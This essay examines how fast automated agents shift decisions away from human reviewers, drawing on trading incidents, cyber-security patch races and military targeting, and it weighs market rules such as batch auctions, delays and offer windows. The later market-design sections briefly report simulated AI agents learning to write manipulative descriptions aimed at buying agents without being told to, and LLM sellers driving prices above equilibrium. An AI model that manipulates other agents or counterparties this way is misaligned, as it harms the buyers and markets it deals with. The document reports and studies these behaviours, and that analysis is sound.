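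However, much of a research project is spent waiting for experiments, and a faster model doesn't shorten that wait. If a round of research takes four hours of an agent's work and four hours of computing, a model that works eight times as fast cuts the round from 8 hours to 4.5. If the experiment needs 20 hours of computing, the round shrinks only from 24 hours to 20.5. To speed up further, the laboratory needs more chips for its experiments, and getting them depends more on money than on having a fast model.

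Some improvements also cannot be repeated. Once OpenAI's engineers fixed the memory problem in Codex, they could not gain the same 25-fold improvement again. The model they used to find the problem, GPT-6 Astra, is on sale, so other companies can use it to look for similar problems in their own systems. A laboratory would gain a lasting lead from this loop only if its private models kept finding improvements faster than rivals could find or copy them.

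## Who decides when agents act faster than people can follow?

Faster agents can also shift authority within the organisation that runs them. Suppose a company's agent places 600 orders an hour, and the purchasing manager needs three minutes to assess one properly. The manager can assess 20 an hour, or about 3 percent. With r reviewers, m minutes per review and n actions per hour,

share assessed = 60 × r / (m × n)

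If the company switches to an agent that is twice as fast and hires nobody, the share halves.

Somebody has to choose which 20 orders the manager sees. If the agent places every order under $500 without asking, the person who set that limit has decided most purchases in advance. Defaults matter just as much. If an order goes ahead unless the manager objects within 30 seconds, the manager must either object before understanding it or let it through. If the order lapses unless the manager approves it, the manager keeps a real veto, but the company can buy only as fast as the manager can read the orders.

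When an agent completes an action before anyone can assess it, the power to decide lies with whoever set the agent's goals, limits and defaults. That person may be a director, or a programmer who left an old setting in place years ago without realizing it would ever affect a decision.

### A selling rule with no price limit

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. According to the regulators' explanation, summarised in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, an investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The algorithm sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading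 Commission, which regulates American futures markets, reports that the contracts were worth over $4 billion and that sellers were already having trouble finding buyers.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the final report by staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The selling algorithm starts |
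| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency firms that had been buying the contracts begin to sell, and the price falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
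| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at ordinary prices |

The rule treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more. But much of the volume came from fast firms passing the same contracts back and forth. Suppose the market would trade 10,000 contracts a minute without the algorithm, and each contract the algorithm sells leads to k trades in total. Then

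next minute's volume = 10,000 + 0.09 × k × this minute's volume

If k is 1, volume settles at about 11,000 contracts and the algorithm sells about 990 a minute. If k is 5, volume settles at about 18,200 and the algorithm sells about 1,640 a minute. If k is above 11, volume and the algorithm's selling both keep growing.

The investor made its important decision before the sale began, when it chose this rule. In an earlier sale, the investor had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that accounted for price and time. This time, the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

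The fastest firms in the market did not control what happened. They were trying to sell contracts that nobody else wanted. Traders who exploit price differences between markets spread the selling elsewhere within minutes, Chilton writes. Many firms' automated systems then stopped trading so that people could check what was going on. With so few quotes left, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges, though slower than the trading firms, later cancelled those trades.

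Chilton concludes that there was "no one culprit". In 2016, the British trader Navinder Singh Sarao pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with orders he meant to cancel. The CFTC had alleged that his orders contributed to the crash. Whoever was to blame, the instability was shared, and no firm gained lasting power from it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The algorithm in the flash crash did what its user had asked. At Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of American share trading, a program followed instructions that nobody knew it still contained. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the failure back nine years.

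1. In 2003, Knight stopped using one function of its order router, the program that splits up orders and sends them to exchanges. It left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, it moved the counter that told this function when an order was complete, and did not test the function again.
3. From July 27, 2012, a technician installed new code that reused the old function's switch, but missed one of eight servers. Nobody checked the work.
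4. At 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending e-mails about the error. Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but the firm had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted.
5. Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for trades that were already complete.

Senior staff saw a huge position building up soon after the market opened, but their monitoring tool could not stop orders and did not display the limits. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While its engineers looked for the cause, the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to them.

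In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unintended positions of $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold, and lost over $460 million.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the router. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. Only a program could have reacted in time, and Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk used test data by mistake. It corrected that system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way.

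No executive chose to buy the shares, and the staff who watched them accumulate could not work out how to stop the buying. The outcome depended on old code, one missed server and a limit that was not enforced. The people in charge that day lost control over the purchases, but nobody who wanted that control gained it.

Knight's speed gave it no power over its rivals. Its unwanted trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 percent, and the SEC notes that some other traders got better prices as a result and some got worse ones. Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO, eleven months later. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

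### Finding a flaw and fixing it

In financial markets, an exchange can cancel trades and a regulator can make firms install limits, but in cyber-security nobody can make attackers wait. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers learn of the flaw, and every organisation that uses the software has to install the fix before somebody exploits the flaw.

Several reports from 2026 measure both sides of this contest, mostly with data from 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the same measure for earlier years. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* counts the days until a flaw enters the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. For the defenders, CyberScoop reports figures that the telecoms company Verizon collected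 from more than 13,000 organisations.

| Measure | Before | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time from a fix to the first exploitation | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 | −7 days | Kutscher; Help Net Security |
| Median time until a flaw enters the catalogue | 8.5 days | 5 days | Rapid7 |
| Median time to install a fix everywhere | 32 days | 43 days | CyberScoop |
| Flaws in the catalogue that organisations fixed completely | 38% | 26% | CyberScoop |

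Attackers got faster while defenders got slower. A negative mean indicates that exploitation began before a fix was available on average, but not necessarily for most flaws. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the fix and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean would also be −7 days. Rapid7's figures are similarly skewed, with a mean of 28.5 days and a median of 5. The rows also cover different sets of flaws, so subtracting 5 days from 43 doesn't show how long a typical organisation was exposed.

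Rapid7 found that attackers exploited about 0.8 percent of newly disclosed flaws in 2025, though this was at least eight times the share in 2022. Attackers can concentrate on a few useful flaws, while defenders have to deal with all of them and often cannot tell which will turn out to be dangerous.

These figures are not evidence that AI caused the change. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) notes that its data predate the latest AI models. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the rise in exploitation to slow and incomplete patching. Kutscher acknowledges that attackers were using AI but does not regard 2025 as the year it directly caused breaches.

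Some of the attackers' speed comes from preparation. In 2022, a group that broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand its access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. By 2025, the median was 22 seconds. Kutscher explains that during the break-in, the first group now often sets up what the second will need. As with Knight's router, somebody made the decision before the fast step began.

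Attackers who avoid attention keep their access longest. In 2025, intruders overall went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, while spies went unnoticed for a median of 122. Speed can help an attacker break in, but the attacker keeps control of the victim's systems only until the victim notices and removes the intruder.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, many people expected AI to help attackers much more than defenders. PHP is a programming language behind some 70 percent of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers found several bugs in it in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them. In 2026, the security company Calif, with some help from AI, showed that attackers could. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The largest web hosts received fixes before the public release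 on October 21.

Word leaked early that something serious was coming. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17. On the day of the release, the security company CrowdSec blocked an attempt at 10:37 UTC. The official description of the flaws appeared at 13:34 and the fix at 14:00 (CrowdSec, *PHP2Shell in the Wild*, 2026). Attackers were therefore already trying to exploit the flaws before anyone who waited for the public fix could install it.

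Yet the attempts mostly failed. A day after the release, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). By October 26, CrowdSec had seen attempts from 1,187 internet addresses. New addresses were appearing at a steady rate of about 130 a day, and there was still no mass exploitation.

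According to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026), the American cyber-security agency confirmed some successful attacks on the same day. The most serious known campaign was small. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes intrusions into 24 firewalls, mostly on October 23 and 24, which the security company Dream attributes to a Chinese group. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) reports that the attackers had help from AI. They concentrated on an organisation linked to the American government, and Dream thinks they probably still had access to it. By comparison, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) puts the number of exposed systems that might have the flaws at over 22.6 million.

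Whittaker, who had expected a wave of attacks, credits the secrecy before the release but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. The defenders' head start came from the order in which people learned of the flaws, which the researchers and the PHP Foundation could largely decide, rather than from reacting quickly. Large hosts benefited most, while smaller organisations had to wait for the public fix. If a hostile group had found the flaws first, it could have told nobody. Amazon's early sightings suggest that a few skilled attackers did find or steal the details.

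Most attackers gained little in the days before the fix, though one group may have gained lasting access to a valuable target. Everyone else shared the disruption, including banks in Japan that went offline. In early December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. If the precautions helped keep successful attacks rare, counting the victims cannot settle that question.

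### Why armies might automate against their own wishes

War also lacks a referee, and responding late can do far more harm. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out this worry about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement. He focuses on two of their features: they may operate faster than people, and they reduce human control over battlefield decisions.

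A state that expects its opponent to fight at machine speed may fear that its own officers will still be assessing the first attack when the second arrives. That fear gives it a reason to automate, even if it would rather keep people in charge. In a crisis, the fear of losing quickly also makes striking first more tempting. Both pressures grow because rivals cannot easily see what a weapon's software can do and may assume the worst.

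A simple game with invented numbers shows how both sides can end up worse off. If only one side automates, it gains 3 in military advantage and the other side loses 3. Any side that automates also loses 1 because of the risk of accidents and unwanted escalation. The first number in each cell is side A's result.

| | B keeps human review | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human review | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
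| A automates | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

Each side does better by automating, whatever the other does. When both automate, neither gains a speed advantage, but both bear the risk. This resembles the equipment race between trading firms, except that an accident can start or widen a war. If the downside of automating were 4 instead of 1, however, both sides would keep human review, because automating would leave a side worse off even if the other did not automate. The argument therefore depends on how much an army gains from deciding faster.

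Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay doubt that the gain is so large. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and human judgement about how to use the predictions more valuable. Both are scarce in war, and an enemy will try to corrupt them. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect uncertainty and friction within armies rather than quick robotic wars and sudden shifts in military power.

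In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argues that military competition in AI doesn't amount to an arms race, but he accepts that it could speed up war and weaken human control. He adds that merely believing in a race could lead states to cut corners on testing.

### Seventy-two seconds to choose a target

The better evidence in this debate concerns systems that suggest targets for people to approve, since neither side can point to a war between two fully automated armies. Emelia Probasco studied one such system, the American military's Maven Smart System, in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). With its help, about 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of the more than 2,000 targeting staff used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to strike a target. If 20 people shared that work equally,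 each would have 72 seconds per decision.

People still decide in such a system, but they depend on what the software shows them and in what order. *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli magazine +972, relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that an AI system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers said the army knew that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong.

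By this account, senior commanders made the important decisions before any officer looked at a name. They had accepted the error rate and limited how many civilians a strike on a junior militant could kill. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

In these cases, speed shifted authority to higher ranks and to the software. The army with the faster system could attack more targets, and the harm to the people attacked was irreversible. It is much less clear that this advantage lasts against an opponent able to build the same system. Choosing targets faster also doesn't determine what a war is for or how it ends.

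Governments are preparing for more automation anyway. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. The target date for it to begin operating is October 1, 2027, under an internal memo dated November 30, 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The plan shows how important these weapons are to the Pentagon, but not that it would let them choose targets alone.

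Nine days before the memo, governments meeting in Geneva had agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to write a text. Governments have not yet decided whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the drafting and the American command both stay on schedule, the command will have been running for about a year when the draft is due.

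## Which rules make speed matter less, and what do they cost?

Most markets, unlike two rival armies, have an operator that can make every participant wait. An exchange or online marketplace decides when to process each order, so it can change how much a head start is worth. Some rules reduce the reward for being first, while others keep the reward the same but change who gets it.

### Collecting orders and processing them together

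A batch auction collects all the orders that arrive over a set interval and ignores which came first. An early version of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* proposed one auction per second, and the published version suggested one every tenth of a second.

1. Traders send, change or cancel orders during the interval without seeing one another's.
2. The exchange finds the price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers offer. Everyone who trades gets that price.
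3. If buyers or sellers at exactly that price want to trade more than is available, the exchange divides the shares among them in proportion to the size of their orders.

In the earlier example, a share's value jumps to 110 cents while a stale quote still offers it at 101. In continuous trading, the first firm to respond buys it at 101. In a batch auction, firms compete by bidding more. If the quote's owner fails to cancel and three firms bid 108, 109 and 110 for the one share, the price settles between 109 and 110, so the winning firm gains at most 1 cent at the owner's expense, instead of 9.

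A lead still matters if the auction closes after the faster order arrives but before the slower one does. If news comes at a random moment, the chance of this is

δ / T

where δ is the lead and T is the length of the interval, as long as δ is shorter than T. A lead of 100 microseconds matters in 0.1 percent of 100-millisecond intervals. Among AI agents, a lead of 2 seconds matters in about 3 percent of one-minute intervals. But an agent that answers a full minute before its rival would always make an earlier auction, so the interval has to be longer than the usual differences in response time.

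Traders can try to exploit the auction's other steps. A fast firm can commit slightly later and so use fresher news, which is why some exchanges end auctions at a random moment. The rule for ties, which divides shares in proportion to order size, also rewards exaggerated orders. If 100 shares are available and two buyers each ask for 100, they get 50 each. If one asks for 900 instead, it gets 90, but it risks having to buy all 900 if more sellers appear.

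### How long should everyone wait?

Batching delays trades and prices. An order that arrives at a random moment waits half an interval on average, and no new price appears until the auction ends. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the total cost as U-shaped, because long intervals make prices stale and short ones bring back the race. A simple version is

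total cost = w × T/2 + L × δ/T

Here w is the cost of each second of average waiting, and L is what races would cost if speed decided all of them. The total is lowest when

T = √(2Lδ/w)

The best interval therefore grows with the square root of the lead. Suppose 100 milliseconds is best for trading firms that differ by 100 microseconds. If L and w stayed the same, agents that differ by 2 seconds, a lead 20,000 times as long, would need an interval about 141 times as long, or about 14 seconds.

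Theorists disagree about how much the delay matters. Aldridge cites a model by Du and Zhu in which unpredictable news makes it best to trade far more often than news arrives. In her own model, batch auctions produce less total benefit than continuous trading, partly because even the most urgent traders have to wait. Her company is developing a rival design that hides orders instead of batching them.

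Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, took orders from a continuous market and matched them in auctions one second apart. The trades and prices were nearly the same, which suggests that a short delay does little harm. Auctions one minute apart made price crashes significantly less severe. However, traders would probably send different orders under different rules.

### What happened when Taiwan stopped batching

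The Taiwan Stock Exchange used to trade mainly through batch auctions. Between 2010 and 2014, it cut the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5, which improved overall market quality, according to Twu and Wang's *Call auction frequency and market quality* (2018). It switched to continuous trading on March 23, 2020. The exchange gave efficiency and transparency as its reasons in *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024).

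If auctions protect traders with stale quotes, those traders should have lost more after the switch to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, tested this with Taiwan's 100 largest listed companies. They compared trading from November 2019 to January 2020 with trading from May to July 2020, and used similar Korean shares to separate the effect of the switch from that of the pandemic.

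| Basis points of the share price | With auctions | With continuous trading | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses as prices move in the 15 seconds after a trade | 4.7 | 8.4 | +36% |
| What remains for the quote's owner | 17.7 | 15.1 | −11% |
| Total spread that investors pay | 22.4 | about 23.5 | +5% |

Traders who posted quotes lost more after Taiwan gave up auctions, as the theory predicts. But the rest of the spread shrank, perhaps because firms could adjust their holdings at any moment. This offset much of the loss, and all of it in the sample's less heavily traded shares. The net cost of giving up auctions was therefore much smaller than the 17 percent that Aquilina and colleagues estimate London investors would save if the races ended. Taiwan's five-second auctions were also 50 times as long as the tenth of a second in the published proposal, so shorter ones might have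 kept the protection with less delay.

Other analyses favour the switch to continuous trading. Aldridge reports that Lee, Riccò and Wang found it improved liquidity and price efficiency in small and medium-sized companies. Faster traders captured more of the gains, while individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Citadel Securities, a large high-speed trading firm with an interest in the outcome, reports narrower spreads, 18 percent lower volatility and 15 percent more trading in *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022). Indriawan and colleagues, however, found wider spreads and no clear improvement in price efficiency among the largest companies.

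Taiwan kept auctions for the start and end of the day. In October 2020 it introduced auctions every three minutes for orders smaller than the standard lot, as the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Intraday odd lot trading* describes.

### Auctions that run beside a continuous market

Several European trading venues run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, and investors can choose between them. The auctions' share of European equity trading doubled from 3.1 percent in 2022 to 6.2 percent in 2025, according to *Call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026) by ESMA, the European Union's financial markets regulator.

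Investors may be choosing the auctions to avoid faster traders. *SMSG advice to ESMA on its Call for Evidence* (2026), from ESMA's Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group, gives this as a partial explanation, because the auctions' random length removes the advantage of speed. Or investors may be avoiding limits on dark pools, which are venues that hide orders before a trade. ESMA saw auction trading rise in shares whose dark trading it had suspended in October 2025. But the stakeholder group points out that auctions grew at a similar pace in the United Kingdom, which had withdrawn its limit.

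These auctions depend heavily on the continuous market. Aldridge cites a 2019 ESMA review that found 99.9 percent of auction orders took their price limits from prices elsewhere. About 80 percent traded at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices on the continuous market. If every venue switched to such auctions, there would be no continuous price to copy. The growth of these auctions is evidence that some investors want protection from fast traders, but it does not show how well they would set prices without a continuous market.

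The stakeholder group says investors also leave the auctions when markets become turbulent, because some prefer the certainty of an immediate trade. A voluntary auction may therefore protect the fewest people when prices move most and speed races are most profitable.

### Delaying everyone, or only some orders

A speed bump is a delay that an exchange deliberately adds to messages. IEX, an American exchange, adds 350 microseconds to every incoming order. Suppose a sniper's message to trade against an outdated order reaches the exchange 100 microseconds before the owner's message to cancel it. Both messages wait 350 microseconds, so the sniper still trades before the owner can cancel. The delay helps only if the exchange itself updates the order's price. IEX receives other exchanges' prices without the delay, so it can update an order of this kind before the sniper's message gets through.

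An exchange can instead delay only orders that would trade against an existing quote and let cancellations through at once. In the same example, the cancellation takes effect after 100 microseconds and the sniper's order after 350, so the quote's owner avoids the trade. Arbitrum's express lane used a delay in the opposite way, delaying everyone except the trader who had paid.

Such a delay protects only owners who can react before it ends. In the London races, firms outside the top six tried to cancel only about 8 percent of the time when their quotes were at stake. A short delay would therefore mostly help fast firms. It would also let them withdraw a quote from an ordinary investor whose order was already waiting, which would make displayed prices less reliable.

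American regulators have treated the two kinds of delay differently. The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, but in 2020 it rejected a plan by Cboe's EDGA exchange to impose a 4-millisecond delay only on orders that take quotes, because Cboe had not shown that the delay would be fair to the traders it slowed. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of this kind in 2015, and studies disagree about whether it made trading on other exchanges more expensive. Aquilina and colleagues note that regulators worldwide do not broadly agree on what to do about high-frequency trading.

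### Adding chance

A random delay makes a small lead less reliable. If each message waits for a random time between zero and W, a firm with a lead of δ beats a single rival with probability

1 − (1 − δ/W)²/2

With a lead of 100 microseconds, the faster firm wins 60 percent of the time if W is 1 millisecond and 51 percent if W is 10 milliseconds. In the second case, it has much less reason to pay for another microsecond.

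A firm can get around a random-delay rule by sending copies of its message. If the exchange draws a new delay for each message, a firm that sends ten copies beats an equally fast rival that sends one about 91 percent of the time. The exchange therefore has to give all of a firm's messages the same delay or limit how many the firm may send.

Unlike a batch auction, a random delay does not reduce the profit from winning a race. The winner still buys at the stale price, and a quote's owner who faces two equally fast snipers still loses two races out of three. Firms may spend less on speed, but investors still pay for the races through the spread.

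### Equal cables, trading halts and request limits

Exchanges commonly give every customer in their data centre a cable of the same length, so that no firm can gain speed by buying a better spot in the building. Light travels about 20 centimetres per nanosecond in optical fibre, so the 43 nanoseconds that separate the quickest participants on Eurex correspond to less than 9 metres of cable. Firms can still gain speed through their chips, their programs or their microwave links to other cities.

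A trading halt gives people time to work out what is happening. The Taiwan Stock Exchange postpones trading in a share if the next price would be more than 3.5 percent away from the average price over the previous five minutes. A halt can interrupt a crash, as the five-second pause did in 2010, but it has no effect on ordinary races, which are usually worth about half a tick. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, or sell something similar on a market that is still open.

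A limit on requests stops an operator from flooding a system with messages, but it does not help against a rival whose single message arrives first. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first live marketplaces for AI agents already have rules on registration and request rates. Such a limit has to apply to each operator rather than each agent, because otherwise an operator with 50 agents could send 50 times as many requests as an operator with one. ERC-8004, a draft standard for identifying agents, gives each agent its own identity, so a marketplace would still have to find out which agents belong to the same operator.

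### Making a buying agent wait for several offers

The operator of a buying agent could counter first-proposal bias with an offer window, in which the agent asks several sellers for offers and waits until a deadline to compare them. With a 30-second window, the agent would compare offers that arrive after 2, 8 and 25 seconds. In the earlier restaurant example, waiting half a minute for three offers would save the buyer $2.50 on average.

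Sellers could undermine a simple window. A fast seller could make an offer that expires after five seconds, forcing the agent to decide before the window closes. A seller that sees its rivals' offers could wait until the last moment and undercut them by a cent. To prevent both, offers would have to stay secret and remain open until the deadline. Keeping an offer open is costly for a hotel with one room left, because it would have to hold the room for a customer who may not want it.

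Nobody appears to have tested an offer window with language-model agents. Bansal and colleagues showed the problem an offer window would address, but did not make their agents wait. The closest evidence comes from the shopping procedure described earlier, which made an agent check its decision before buying but not wait for slower sellers.

After the window closes, the agent still reads the offers in some order. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, agents chose the first option in 56.3 percent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 percent when the marketing cue under test had little effect. A marketplace could shuffle the offers for each buyer, which would spread the advantage of being first evenly among sellers. *Advertising to Agents* recommends shuffling lists of software tools, but does not test it as part of a complete design.

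Shuffling makes the market fairer to sellers without making the agent a better buyer. If three offers are shuffled, an agent that always takes the first would buy from each seller about a third of the time, including the most expensive one. Kireyev therefore treats resistance to order effects as a test a model must pass before its preferences can be measured. An operator could also show its agent the same offers in two different orders and check whether the choice changes, which roughly doubles the inference cost of the decision.

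Competition may also shift from speed to something else. *Toolflation* (2026) simulated a market for software tools that shuffled the list of tools for every question and hid prices and brand names, so sellers could compete only through their descriptions. Their agents began writing descriptions designed to attract buying agents without being told to, and this distorted the market.

### Do auctions work when the traders are AI agents?

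Chen and colleagues compared batch auctions with continuous trading in a simulated prediction market, where people bet on events such as the release of a dataset. Some traders had strong or weak agents, and others were slow. In 40 simulated markets with simple programmed agents, batch auctions raised the slow traders' average result from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 9.2. They also brought prices closer to what all the available evidence justified.

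The researchers then ran six markets in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 read the news. Batch auctions improved the market's overall score in all six, but no longer protected the slow traders. Such a rule removes the advantage of speed, but traders with better judgement keep theirs. Six simulated markets are a small sample, but the result is a reason to test the rule with the agents that will use it.

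Agents may also find new ways to profit from an auction. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), households' agents traded electricity in repeated auctions. When all of them used language models, the sellers exploited the buyers' lack of good alternatives and gradually pushed prices above the Nash equilibrium, where no trader could do better by changing only its own bid. *Fundamental market design as a layer of AI-agent alignment* (2026) warns that adaptive agents may learn to delay their orders or withdraw their offers if the rules reward it.

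Formal rules can be better than leaving agents to bargain freely. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compared free negotiation with several rules for pairing agents, and concluded that designed rules are indispensable for preventing market failure. Its markets had only five agents on each side, and some rules may have been too complicated for the models to understand.

### What do protocols and laws require?

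The main technical standards for agent commerce do not specify who gets a scarce item when several agents want it. Aldridge reviewed three of them in September 2026. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, x402 lets them pay, and ERC-8004 identifies them and records their reputation. Without a shared rule, each seller or marketplace has to choose its own, and the easiest one to program is probably to serve whoever pays first.

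A law could require marketplaces to publish how often the first, second and third replies win, and at what prices. Buyers could then see whether their agents were ignoring cheaper offers. European consumer law already requires marketplaces that let people search across sellers to explain the main factors behind their rankings, so a marketplace that ranks sellers partly by response time may have to disclose this. But the duty doesn't cover a buying agent's own habit of taking the first reply. No law or widely used protocol appeared to require an offer window in late 2026.

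### Who would have to act?

Each rule needs somebody with the power to impose it, and that party often has a reason not to.

| Rule | Who could impose it | Why they might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Batch auctions | An exchange, or a regulator for all exchanges | Less trading and less income from selling speed |
| Delay only for orders that take quotes | An exchange, with a regulator's approval | Possible unfairness to the traders it slows |
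| Random delay | An exchange | Customers would pay less for fast connections |
| Trading halt | Regulators and exchanges together | Investors cannot sell when they most want to |
| Request limit | An exchange or marketplace | The heaviest users may pay the most fees |
| Offer window | The buyer's operator or a marketplace | Customers may give up on slow purchases |
| Random order of offers | A marketplace | It could no longer sell the first place |
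| Disclosure of response-time effects | A legislature | Marketplaces may lobby against revealing how they make sales |

Taiwan's experience helps explain why exchanges resist batching. Indriawan and colleagues found that trading volume rose after the switch from batch auctions to continuous trading, probably because of sniping. Exchanges earn fees on that volume. By 2021, Cboe was the only American exchange operator with permission to run batch auctions, and it planned to run them on one of its smaller exchanges, alongside continuous trading.

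The offer window is the easiest of these rules to introduce, because a buyer's operator can adopt it without anyone's permission and keeps the savings. But buyers may not know they need it, just as participants in Project Deal did not notice that their weaker agents got worse prices.

### The case for leaving speed alone

A rule that slows one market may send traders to another. ESMA's stakeholder group estimates that investors outside the European Union start more than half of all transactions in EU shares. These investors can trade in London or elsewhere if they dislike a new European rule. When British and European rules on dark trading diverged in 2021, some trading moved to British dark pools for a while. AI agents could move even more easily, since they can connect to a second marketplace in seconds.

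A market that protects slow traders may also attract them, as the growth of Europe's auctions suggests. A marketplace that imposes a window could lose its fastest sellers but attract buyers who want to compare offers.

Another objection is that rewarding speed encourages useful investment. A restaurant that answers quickly saves its customers time, and a fast trading firm can afford to offer a narrower spread. Chen and colleagues cite a distinction by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that helps separate useful speed from waste. Trading early on news that will soon be public earns private profit but does little for society, whereas discovering something that would otherwise stay hidden can benefit others.

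The length of a window determines which gains in speed still help a seller. With a one-minute window, a seller that cuts its response time from ten minutes to 50 seconds can now compete for the sale. Cutting it further to one second gains the seller nothing from that buyer, and the buyer loses little if the seller stays at 50 seconds, because it was going to wait a minute anyway. For someone who needs an ambulance or a locksmith, a minute's wait could do more harm than a bad price, and taking the first acceptable offer may be the right rule.
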